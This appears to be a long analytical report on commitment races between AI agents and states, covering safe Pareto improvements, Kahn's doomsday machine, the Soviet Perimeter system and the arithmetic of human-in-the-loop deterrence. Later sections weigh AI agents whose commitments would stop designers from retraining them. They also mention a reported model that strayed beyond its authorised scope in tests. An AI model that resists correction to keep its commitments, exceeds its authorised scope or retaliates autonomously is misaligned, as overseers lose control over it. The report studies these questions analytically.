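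With an 82% chance of acceptance, the agents lose the whole $10 almost one time in five, and the agent deciding whether to accept gets an average of $3.28 instead of $4. But rivals that know about the policy gain nothing by demanding too much. The policy also works fairly well when the agents honestly disagree about what is fair. In the example with computing power, A thinks B deserves 33 units and B asks for 50. A would accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, which is much better than a guaranteed war.

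But a rival that had already bound itself to demand $6, without considering how anyone would respond, would go on demanding it. Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky's agent isn't the kind he had in mind, because it turns down money to discourage a demand that has already been made. He agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but worried that people might not build them. Most expert accounts of rationality tell an agent to choose the best response to what others do, and an AI might absorb this idea early and be caught in a race before it could improve its own reasoning.

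Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general decision theory. He thought it equally plausible that the agents would all try to win the race as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

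Kokotajlo later suggested looking beyond simple decision rules. An AI might have a firm rule against letting others exploit it, or might put off thinking about what particular adversaries could demand until it understood bargaining better. Another participant objected that a would-be exploiter could adopt an equally firm rule against compromise, for the same reasons. Kokotajlo agreed this could happen but expected AGIs to manage such conflicts better than people do. Dai doubted they would, since AIs that learn from people might also learn to give in to threats.

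So none of the three defended a worked-out solution. They disagreed mainly about how likely advanced AIs are to find one in time. In an arms race, that likelihood depends partly on how carefully the AIs' designers prepare them.

### A solution that its author came to doubt

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents need not rush to commit if they learn about each other mainly by simulation. Each could refuse to simulate the other, think for as long as it liked, and commit to a demand the other would probably accept. Only then would it look at what the other had done.

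The author soon had doubts, including that an agent might imagine its rival accurately by accident, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later, after an exchange with a commenter, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose A intends to refuse every excessive demand. Some rivals will have committed irrevocably to such demands without considering A's response. Refusing them deters nobody and leads to a fight, so A would do better to make an exception for rivals that committed before they could have known about the exception. But that exception rewards rivals for committing blindly to extreme demands, so the race may start again.

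The commenter thought refusal could still be a deterrent, because an agent would consider how others treat immovable agents before deciding whether to become one. The author came to think this might be right, but was no longer certain that commitment races would end fairly.

Another part of the post may survive the flaw. It proposes penalties that grow with the size of the excess demand, so that a small conflict doesn't turn into a disaster. Each side first destroys whatever the other holds beyond the share it was prepared to leave. It then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each cuts the other to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves them three points short, and so on until both have 47%. The same rule gives these results for larger demands:

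| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 67% | Nothing |

The second penalty discourages extreme demands. If a rival that wanted 51% never cut A's share below 49%, A could demand 70% at no extra risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asked for just 30%. The second penalty would leave A with 28%, but the rival would get only 9%, so the more reasonable side can lose a great deal by enforcing the rule.

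The scheme also works only if both sides have adopted proportionate penalties and can inflict them accurately. Two AIs dividing computing power might manage that, but a state could hardly destroy three percentage points of a rival's lead in AI and be confident that the rival would respond in proportion.

### A delay before commitments bind

A proposed protocol called Boomerang would let rivals take back a commitment made in haste. They would register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which would record when each one arrived. No commitment would bind until a fixed period had passed. Before then, each side would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and would reveal the decision only after the period ended. Without the seal, a side could prove early that it had decided to keep its commitment, and the sides would race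 to do so first.

Only the side that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's. If A registered a demand for 60% one second before B did, B could submit "I withdraw unless A does" and get 40% instead of a fight. Both would know who registered first, and only B would have this safe option, so the obvious choice would be for B to take it. B might still stand firm in the hope that A would withdraw.

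Another rule lets the two sides improve on a hasty result. In the protocol's version of Chicken, Alice gains 10 by driving straight and Bob loses 20 by swerving into a shrubbery. Bob could offer to pay Alice one unit and publicly admit she is the braver driver, provided both stop. Alice would then gain 11, and Bob would lose only 1.

The protocol still favours whoever registers first, so there would be one race at the very beginning. It also works only if rivals can't easily bind themselves in some other way. A state with an automatic weapon could ignore the register. A side could also announce its decision publicly and have a trusted go-between submit it, which would defeat the purpose of the seal. Or it could stand firm even when doing so left it worse off, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Rivals would be more likely to accept the rules before they knew whom the rules would favour,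 as with Forethought's agreements to share power.

### Making a clash less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) keeps each side's demands the same but reduces the damage if those demands conflict. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the sides would have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

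Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can either demand the desert or refrain. If both countries have armies, the payoffs are:

| With armies | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
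| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also have no armies. If both then demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1, while the other three results would stay the same. But no representative would choose this freely, because a country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader 5 and its victim −5.

The solution is for both countries to tell their representatives to do without an army, but to treat a clash of demands as if each side still lost 3. The representatives now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have gone to war, they clash harmlessly and each country gets 1.

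For example, in one equilibrium each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. With armies, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. Under the new instructions, each gets 1. The new instructions would help the countries more if their representatives were more aggressive, and would do no harm if the representatives never clashed. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, or one of them could keep its army and invade. Programs that read each other could enforce this condition.

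An AI could achieve something similar by adopting a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about something unimportant as much as about what it really wants to protect. Suppose a state's AI valued a worthless monument as highly as the state's data centres. A rival would be just as likely to win concessions by threatening the monument. If the threat failed and the rival carried it out, destroying the monument would do less damage than attacking the data centres and might well take fewer resources.

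DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose another method in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each side's program makes its original demand. If the demands conflict and both programs use this method, they search for an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one version leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the example where both AIs demand 60%, each would then get at least 40%.

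### When safe Pareto improvements fail

The two sides may disagree about which improvement to use, since some will favour one side more than the other, but this dispute is smaller than the original one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for SPIs in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They found many more SPIs, and larger ones, when the players could commit to pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an SPI, because the players then had to bargain over the money.

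Some games have no SPI of this kind. The SPI in the desert example relies on a harmless option that the representatives would otherwise never use, and a race may have no such option. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's criterion, the Chicken game described earlier has no SPI even if the developers can pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that players in such games could sell an outsider a contract that pays out if things go badly. That might work for a trade dispute, but few investors would buy a contract that paid out only after a race between two developers had ended in catastrophe.

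An SPI might also encourage AIs to demand more. If they expect a clash to be nearly harmless, they have less reason to be moderate, just as people with insurance may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects an AI to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage its rival to demand more. How an AI would check that is an open question.

Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about the worthless monument has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because they could lead a rival to destroy something it values. It would lack that reason if it set its demands first, expecting any threats to fall on a monument it didn't yet care about. If AIs race to commit, they may make their demands first and lose the chance to use a surrogate goal.

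The Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. It thinks advanced AIs would probably use SPIs without special help, but that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. In its example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The AI would then have to judge for itself whether humans were unreachable.

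## What does the doomsday machine show about keeping a human in the loop?

The doomsday machine shows that taking people out of a threat can make it more credible, but then nobody can stop the machine from retaliating by mistake. A system has a human in the loop if it can't take a given step until a person approves. When a rival has little to gain from attacking, even a small chance that this person will approve retaliation is enough to deter it. The case for automation is stronger when the rival has a lot to gain, as it might in a race to AGI.

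### The machine Herman Kahn rejected

In an essay on the arms race, Kahn (1960) imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy the earth. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Kahn did not want anyone to build it. He called it almost a caricature and used it to show what was wrong with how people talked about deterrence.

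Kahn thought a deterrent should have six properties, and he expected the machine to do well on five of them.

| Property | How the machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything people could devise |
| Inexorable | An enemy could hardly destroy it first, and no human could lose the will to use it |
| Persuasive | Anyone could understand what it would do |
| Cheap | It would probably cost little compared with existing forces |
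| Not prone to accidents | Safer than complicated forces spread across submarines, silos and aircraft, though still not safe enough |
| Controllable | Nobody could intervene |

Kahn rejected the machine because of what would happen if deterrence failed. A failure would "kill too many people, and kill them too automatically".

Giving a person control of the trigger would not have satisfied Kahn. He thought no Western government would pay billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He also thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly risk 100 or 200 million deaths, but not 1 or 2 billion, even if the more destructive system deterred better. A human in the loop therefore answers only part of his objection, because he also objected to how much harm the threat would do if a person or a machine carried it out.

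Kahn also imagined a version for lesser provocations, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would destroy the world after any violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine, so the two commitments would be incompatible. He thought that even with only one machine, nobody could write an unambiguous list, and the first disagreement about its meaning would end the world. A state that automated its response to signs of an "intelligence recursion" in a rival's research would have the same problem.

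Kahn once worried that some enthusiastic colonel would order a doomsday machine. After two years of briefings, he reported that almost all senior officers and officials disliked the idea. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who he thought cared too much about making deterrence as effective as possible. According to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), most people also preferred a system that a clever enemy could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of starting a war by accident.

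Kahn did not expect every state to be this reluctant. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with the existing order, but a richer and more ambitious state might one day risk everything. He thought such a state would be more likely to use the machine to deter retaliation while it attacked its neighbours than to threaten to destroy the world unless it got its way.

### Why the machine has to be public

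Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the doomsday machine famous. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls in an excerpt published by WTTW that Kubrick borrowed the machine and its name from Kahn. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling the world about it, and a bomber sent by a rogue American commander sets it off. A commitment can't deter people who don't know about it, so the Soviet Union took on all of the machine's risk and got no deterrence.

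### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union later built a system with a similar purpose, and kept it secret too. It needed a way to retaliate if an attack killed everyone with the authority to give the order. The system, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build it:

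1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still works and there is no further sign of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is still alive to give orders.
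4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. This could be a government minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. If that person decides to launch, command missiles take off and radio launch orders to whatever Soviet weapons have survived.

David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, gives the same three conditions: permission from above, evidence of nuclear strikes, and the loss of all communications.

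Early Western reports left out the officer in the loop. Blair (1993), a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders died. He identified a November 1984 Soviet exercise, in which two long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart, as a rehearsal. Blair later called the system semi-automatic. The analyst Pavel Podvig, quoted in Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), says the Soviet Union never built the fully automatic version. Yarynich told Thompson that engineers designed several such systems before 1985 and that the high command rejected them all.

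It is hard to know how much of a safeguard the officer was. Thompson points out that the officer would be a soldier with a checklist, alone underground, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just destroyed the country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." But the officer would face that choice only if a leader had switched the system on, the sensors had detected explosions and the links had failed, so most false alarms would not get that far.

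Yarynich and another former Soviet official also told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might have launched at once. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait for an explosion, which is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. Automating a later step in the process therefore gave leaders more time to think before ordering an attack.

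This purpose didn't require publicity, which helps to explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret from both the Americans and its own arms negotiators. Soviet officials also feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. The United States solved the same problem with people. From 1961 to 1990, it kept an aircraft in the air at all times whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed, and it made sure the Soviets knew.

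### How much a human weakens a threat

Suppose an attack would gain a rival *G*, retaliation would cost it *D*, and a human would carry out the retaliation with probability *h*. The threat deters the rival if *hD* is greater than *G*, so *h* has to be above *G*/*D*. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold depends on the gain as follows:

| Rival's gain | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | More than 1% |
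| 100 | More than 10% |
| 300 | More than 30% |
| 600 | More than 60% |

A rival might gain 10 by seizing disputed territory and lose 1,000 if the threatened state retaliates. If that state's leader would retaliate half the time, the rival's expected loss from attacking is 500, or 50 times its possible gain. A machine that always retaliated would double the expected loss without changing the rival's decision. Wohlstetter records a similar observation by Kahn, that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage.

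A race for lasting dominance might offer a gain of 600. The same leader would then fail to deter the rival, but the machine would succeed. The rival would not have to be sure that the machine existed. If the rival thought there was a probability *c* that it existed, and expected the leader to retaliate half the time if there were no machine, the rival would hold back as long as *c* was above 20%.

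Full automation increases the risk of launching by mistake. If a fully automatic system has a 0.1% chance of a false launch each year, the risk over 30 years is about 3%. A human who stops nine false launches in ten reduces it to about 0.3%. If a false launch would be as bad as a real attack, automation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about one attack every 1,100 years. It almost certainly wouldn't when the rival's gain was 10, because a human already deters the attack, but it might well when the gain was 600.

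But the yearly risk of 0.1% is only an illustration. At 1% a year, the automatic system would have a 26% chance of launching by mistake within 30 years, and it would have to prevent an attack about every 111 years to be worth the risk. There are also safer ways to deter a rival that could gain 600, because in this example the chance of retaliation only has to rise from 50% to just over 60%. Giving launch authority to an officer in a bunker or to an aircrew might be enough.

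The human also has to tell real attacks from false ones. An officer who refused nine in ten launch orders at random would cut the risk of a mistake to 0.3%, but would also cut *h* to 10%. An *h* of 10% would still deter a rival with 10 to gain. To deter one with 600 to gain at the same risk of a mistake, the officer would have to refuse nine in ten mistaken orders and carry out more than six in ten genuine ones.

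### Do automated threats frighten people more?

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses in advance.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

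In the first two studies, each participant read one version. In the third, Members of Parliament read both versions in random order because there were too few of them to split into groups. The first study stated outright who or what would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the other two because a real system might let a human override it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
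|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

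In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable on average. Perhaps they were less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or perhaps they thought giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right. MPs who had read both versions could also have guessed what the researchers were testing.

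Judging by the 39% figure, a human threat can already be quite believable. With the payoffs above, a 39% chance of retaliation would deter any rival with less than 390 to gain.

Making a human threat explicit may achieve part of what automation does. An earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also included a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats, human and automated, were more believable and more effective than the vague one. The automated threat also increased public support for military spending compared with the vague warning, so a state that made such a threat might face a better-armed opponent.

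The experiments also skip the hardest step, convincing a rival that the automatic system exists. Participants learned of it from their own intelligence agencies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that it had such a system. Leaders seldom like to give up control, and no state would show an enemy source code that might reveal a weakness. If automation made threats more effective, states would also have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war or distrusted his own military. They call the experimental effects "meaningful but modest".

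### Would a human catch a false alarm?

The best-known example of a human catching a false alarm is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the computer had made an error and did not report the warning to his superiors. If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation.

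Petrov was responsible for checking the warning, and someone above him would still have had to order a launch, so he may not have been the last person who could have prevented a war. His judgement was correct, but a single case can't show that officers would stop nine false alarms in ten. It does show that a person can doubt a machine for reasons its designers didn't anticipate.

Kahn expected radars to give false alarms, and thought it essential that commanders wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. He worried more about what they might do while they waited. If one side puts its forces on alert as a precaution, the other may see this as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert, which seems to confirm the first side's fears. Two automatic systems could go through this cycle before anyone understood what had started it. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example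 of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in stock market value within minutes.

People may also trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants did an identification task and could change their answers after getting advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were more likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. An officer with a few weeks' training on a new warning system might be in the middle group.

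The people in the experiment were ordinary people doing a task with nothing at stake, so the result is only indirect evidence about nuclear officers. But if automation bias led the human to stop only half of all false launches, the 30-year risk in the earlier calculation would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A system based on machine learning could make the human's job even harder. An officer could check Perimeter's simple rules one by one, but a trained model gives a warning without an explanation that anyone can fully verify. Its developers also have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it with.

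### The case for an American Dead Hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave a president less time to respond to an attack. If the first strike killed the president or cut communications, the United States might not retaliate, and an enemy that expected this would be more tempted to strike. Lowther and McGiffin argued that an automatic system would remove that temptation.

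According to Schwartz and Horowitz, almost everyone else who has written on the question thinks the risks are too great. Critics worry about malfunctions, automation bias and hackers. A terrorist group might trick the system into starting a war between its enemies, or a hostile state might disable it just before attacking.

Short warning times also don't make automation necessary. If the danger is that the president will be dead, someone else can have the authority to respond, as in Perimeter and the American command aircraft. If the danger is that the weapons will be destroyed, a computer could launch them only before the attack arrives, when a false alarm is hardest to rule out. Protecting the weapons would preserve the country's second-strike capability and let a human wait. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend the same approach for countries that fear an automated threat.

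Automation would help most if the survivors had the means and authority to retaliate but an enemy doubted they would want to. Lowther and McGiffin would need to show that this doubt is serious enough to tempt an attacker. Even a small chance of retaliation ought to deter a state that could lose its major cities.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, Britain and France as having made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has made none.

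Under section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty for violations, and Congress could replace it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described this US-Chinese understanding as informal. They would prefer a binding agreement that includes more nuclear powers, with each country also writing it into domestic law.

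Both promises would permit a system like Perimeter, because an officer makes the final decision. They also allow AI to help produce the warnings people act on, so a government could keep its promise and still be vulnerable to automation bias.

Schwartz and Horowitz think verifying compliance with a ban would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. But verification is less of a problem when a state wants to frighten others with an automatic system, because it would have to tell them about the system and so admit to breaking its promise. It is harder to catch a state that builds one secretly as insurance against losing its leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Other states could give it less reason to do so by not threatening its command system.

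### Where the analogy with AI agents holds

The calculation about human retaliation also applies to a threat made by an AI agent. Even if the agent's decision theory requires retaliation, a rival needs to predict the decision of any human who has to approve it. If the human would approve only half the time, the rival with 600 to gain will attack no matter how reliable the agent is.

The analogy is weaker for what triggers the response. Perimeter had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An agent guarding against a rival's AGI would have to act on much more ambiguous signs, before any harm had happened, so it would probably raise many more false alarms. A threat of sabotage also needs less precommitment than a threat of nuclear retaliation, so automating it would add risk but little credibility.

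Modern AI agents are also less predictable than Kahn's machine. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation makes threats credible because computers carry them out regardless of the consequences, unless someone programs them to take those into account. That is true of a set of fixed rules, but developers can't be certain that a trained agent would obey an order to retaliate. A state might remove the human from the loop and find that its rival doubted the machine as much as it had doubted the human.

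### When a human veto strengthens a promise

A human veto (the power to block an action) makes a threat less credible, but its effect on a promise depends on what it can block and who holds it. Suppose A and B are in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, and A has an AI that will automatically stop A's project if B stops. B gets 3 if both stop, 2 if both race and 1 if it stops alone. If A's leaders will overrule the AI and keep racing with probability *v*, stopping is worth 3 − 2*v* to B, so B stops only if *v* is below one half. Here the veto weakens A's promise, much as it would weaken a threat.

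The veto has the opposite effect if it lets people refuse to resume the race. Suppose A's leaders want to restart the project as soon as B has stopped, but every member of a committee must approve. Each member has an independent 30% chance of refusing.

| Members who must approve | Chance that A restarts | Value to B of stopping | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.6 | Races |
| 2 | 49% | 2.02 | Stops |
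| 3 | 34% | 2.31 | Stops |

If the same three people had to approve retaliation, *h* would be only 34%, and A's threat would no longer deter a rival that stood to gain more than about 343. Adding people to the loop can therefore make a state's promises more credible and its threats less so. The benefit would be smaller if A's leaders chose the committee, because its members would probably agree with each other and with the leaders.

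B could also hold the veto itself. If A can't restart without B's approval, B can stop without fearing that A will start again. This fits Schelling's suggestion that the recipient of a promise should be able to enforce or waive it. But B could then race in secret while refusing to let A restart. To prevent this, each side could hold a veto over the other's project, and an outside inspector could release one side from the veto if the other cheated.

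Mistakes also do less harm when a machine is carrying out a promise rather than a threat. A developer whose training run is stopped by a false signal loses some time and can ask for permission to restart, but nobody can take back retaliation. A developer could therefore let an AI stop a project automatically while requiring human approval to restart it or to attack a rival.

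## Will designers build agents that follow through?

Designers will probably build AI agents that keep most ordinary promises, because such agents are useful. But designers also have good reasons to make sure they can stop or correct their agents, and if a designer can change an agent at any time, the agent is only as committed as the designer. It is also unclear how much choice designers have, since training shapes today's models in ways that nobody fully controls.

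### Why a designer would want one

An agent known to keep its word gets deals that other agents don't, as the example of the hitchhiker in the desert shows. *Precommitments* argues that people would much rather work with someone who has committed to cooperating than with someone who keeps recalculating whether cooperation is still worthwhile and could back out at any time.

The essay compares two women who oppose factory farming but like meat. Mary works out at each meal whether eating meat would do any harm, while Jane never eats animal products. Mary needs facts about suppliers that she can't get, and people with an interest in the answer may mislead her. Every exception she makes also makes the next one easier. Jane's rule is cruder, but it protects her values better, and anyone who invites her to dinner knows what to cook.

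A rival could exploit an AI that reasoned like Mary by feeding it false evidence that a promise no longer applied. An AI that reasoned like Jane would be harder to fool and easier to test. But it would also keep its promise when the evidence was genuine.

### Why even a CDT designer would build one

A designer doesn't have to accept functional decision theory to want an agent that follows through. Suppose a designer who reasons by causal decision theory is about to hand its side of the Prisoner's Dilemma to an AI. The rival will inspect the AI and stop racing only if it predicts that the AI will keep a promise to stop. Otherwise both sides race. The prediction is right with probability *q*.

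The expected values are the same as for the FDT developer described earlier. An AI that keeps promises is worth 2 + *q* on average, and one that cheats is worth 4 − 2*q*. A CDT designer accepts these values here because the rival inspects the AI after it is built, so the choice of design causally affects what the rival finds. If *q* is 90%, the AI that keeps promises is worth 2.9 and the one that cheats is worth 2.2. The designer would cheat if it made the final decision itself, so it gains by giving that decision to an AI that keeps promises.

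The argument applies equally well to threats. In the earlier retaliation example, a policy of retaliating had an expected loss of about 10.4, compared with 95.1 for not retaliating. A CDT designer who could show rivals the AI before they decided whether to attack would therefore build one that retaliates.

But the argument covers only rivals whose predictions depend on what the designer builds. A rival might have made up its mind earlier, from a stolen copy of an older model or from the designer's past conduct. Let *m* be the chance that such a rival expects the AI to keep its promise. The promise-keeper is then worth 2 + *m* and the cheat 2 + 2*m*, so a CDT designer prefers the cheat. If the designer has to build one AI without knowing which kind of rival it will meet, and *s* is the chance that the rival has yet to make its prediction, it builds the promise-keeper only if

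*s*(3*q* − 2) > (1 − *s*)*m*.

With *q* at 90% and *m* at 50%, *s* has to be above about 42%.

A CDT designer would do better still with an AI that kept its promises only to rivals who had inspected it before making their predictions. But a rival may not know whether the AI would count it as one of them. A state that has studied a developer for ten years and its new AI for a week has based its prediction on both, so it could reasonably fear that the AI would break its promises. To reassure that state, the designer would have to build an AI that kept its word to everyone, which CDT doesn't always recommend.

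### The advantage of delegating first

In Chicken, the side that visibly commits first does better, so a designer can gain by delegating before its rival does.

Suppose A thinks there is a chance *r* that B has already bound its own AI to race. If A stays flexible, it will give way if B is bound, and both sides will stop if B is flexible too. Binding its AI is worth 4(1 − *r*) to A and staying flexible is worth 3 − 2*r*, so A binds its AI if *r* is below 50%. If B reasons the same way at the same time, both AIs race and both sides get 0.

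Competition could therefore produce agents that follow through before anyone knows how to build them safely. In a game like Chicken, they would be following through on a threat.

### What the designer gives up

A commitment that binds an agent also binds its designer. AI safety researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people stop, correct and retrain it, and most developers want to keep that ability in case they have made a mistake.

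In the example above, the promise-keeper was worth 0.7 more than the cheat. Suppose rivals will trust it only if the designer gives up the power to retrain it. If there is a 1% chance that the AI has a flaw that would cause a loss of 100 unless corrected, giving up that power means an expected loss of 1. This exceeds the 0.7 gain, so the designer is better off keeping the power to retrain, even though rivals then won't trust the AI.

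Flaws of this kind are a current concern. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A developer in that position would be unlikely to want to make its model's dispositions permanent.

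If the designer keeps the power to retrain the agent, a rival has to consider whether the designer will use it. Keeping a promise to stop racing means giving up the most when the rival has already stopped, so that is when the designer would be most tempted to retrain the agent to abandon it. The designer could do this quietly, before the agent had broken its word.

Developers also replace their models often. If each new model had a 95% chance of inheriting a promise intact, the promise would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten replacements. A promise meant to last for years would have to bind the company too, through a contract or a law. The agent might still carry it out faster and more predictably than people would, but most of the commitment would come from the contract or law.

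Switching an AI off breaks only some of its commitments, which narrows the conflict. An AI that is off still keeps a promise not to attack a rival or restart a training run, but it can't deliver something it promised or carry out a threat to retaliate. Retraining is the larger problem because it can undo any of these commitments. A designer could keep the off switch and agree to retrain the AI only with an outside inspector's consent. The designer could then stop a dangerous AI at once, but would have to do without it while seeking the inspector's consent to retrain it.

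Anthropic and OpenAI both put human control first in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes keeping commitments among the widely shared norms that Claude should respect, but gives higher priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down its models. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules at the top of a chain of command and forbids models to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as goals of their own.

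So neither company was trying to build an agent that would hold its maker to a promise. If Claude promised a rival that Anthropic would stop racing, the rival would have little more reason to believe it than if Anthropic had made the promise itself.

### Can designers have the promises without the threats?

Many designers would like an AI that keeps its promises but doesn't carry out threats that have failed. Gauthier's later theory recommends this combination, so it is coherent. But real commitments often include both a promise and a threat.

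"We will stop if you stop, and race if you race" combines a promise with a threat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer can leave the threat out of the AI's commitments. If the rival races, the AI gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping, so it will race anyway. In Chicken, if the rival races, the AI gets 0 by racing and 1 by stopping. An AI committed only to its promises would stop, and a rival that knew this would race. Leaving out the threat therefore works only where punishing a cheat is in the AI's interest.

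A promise to one party can also be a threat to another. A state that promises to defend an ally is threatening anyone who might attack that ally. If the attack comes, an AI designed to keep promises and drop failed threats can't follow both rules. The designer would have to decide in advance which rule took priority, and if an enemy learned that the AI would drop the threat, the promise would do much less to protect the ally.

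Rewarding a model for backing down from its own threats might also make it more likely to break its promises, because it could learn to ignore any commitment that no longer benefits it. Nobody knows how likely this is, but there is some evidence that training on one narrow kind of decision can have wider effects.

### Decision theory learned by accident

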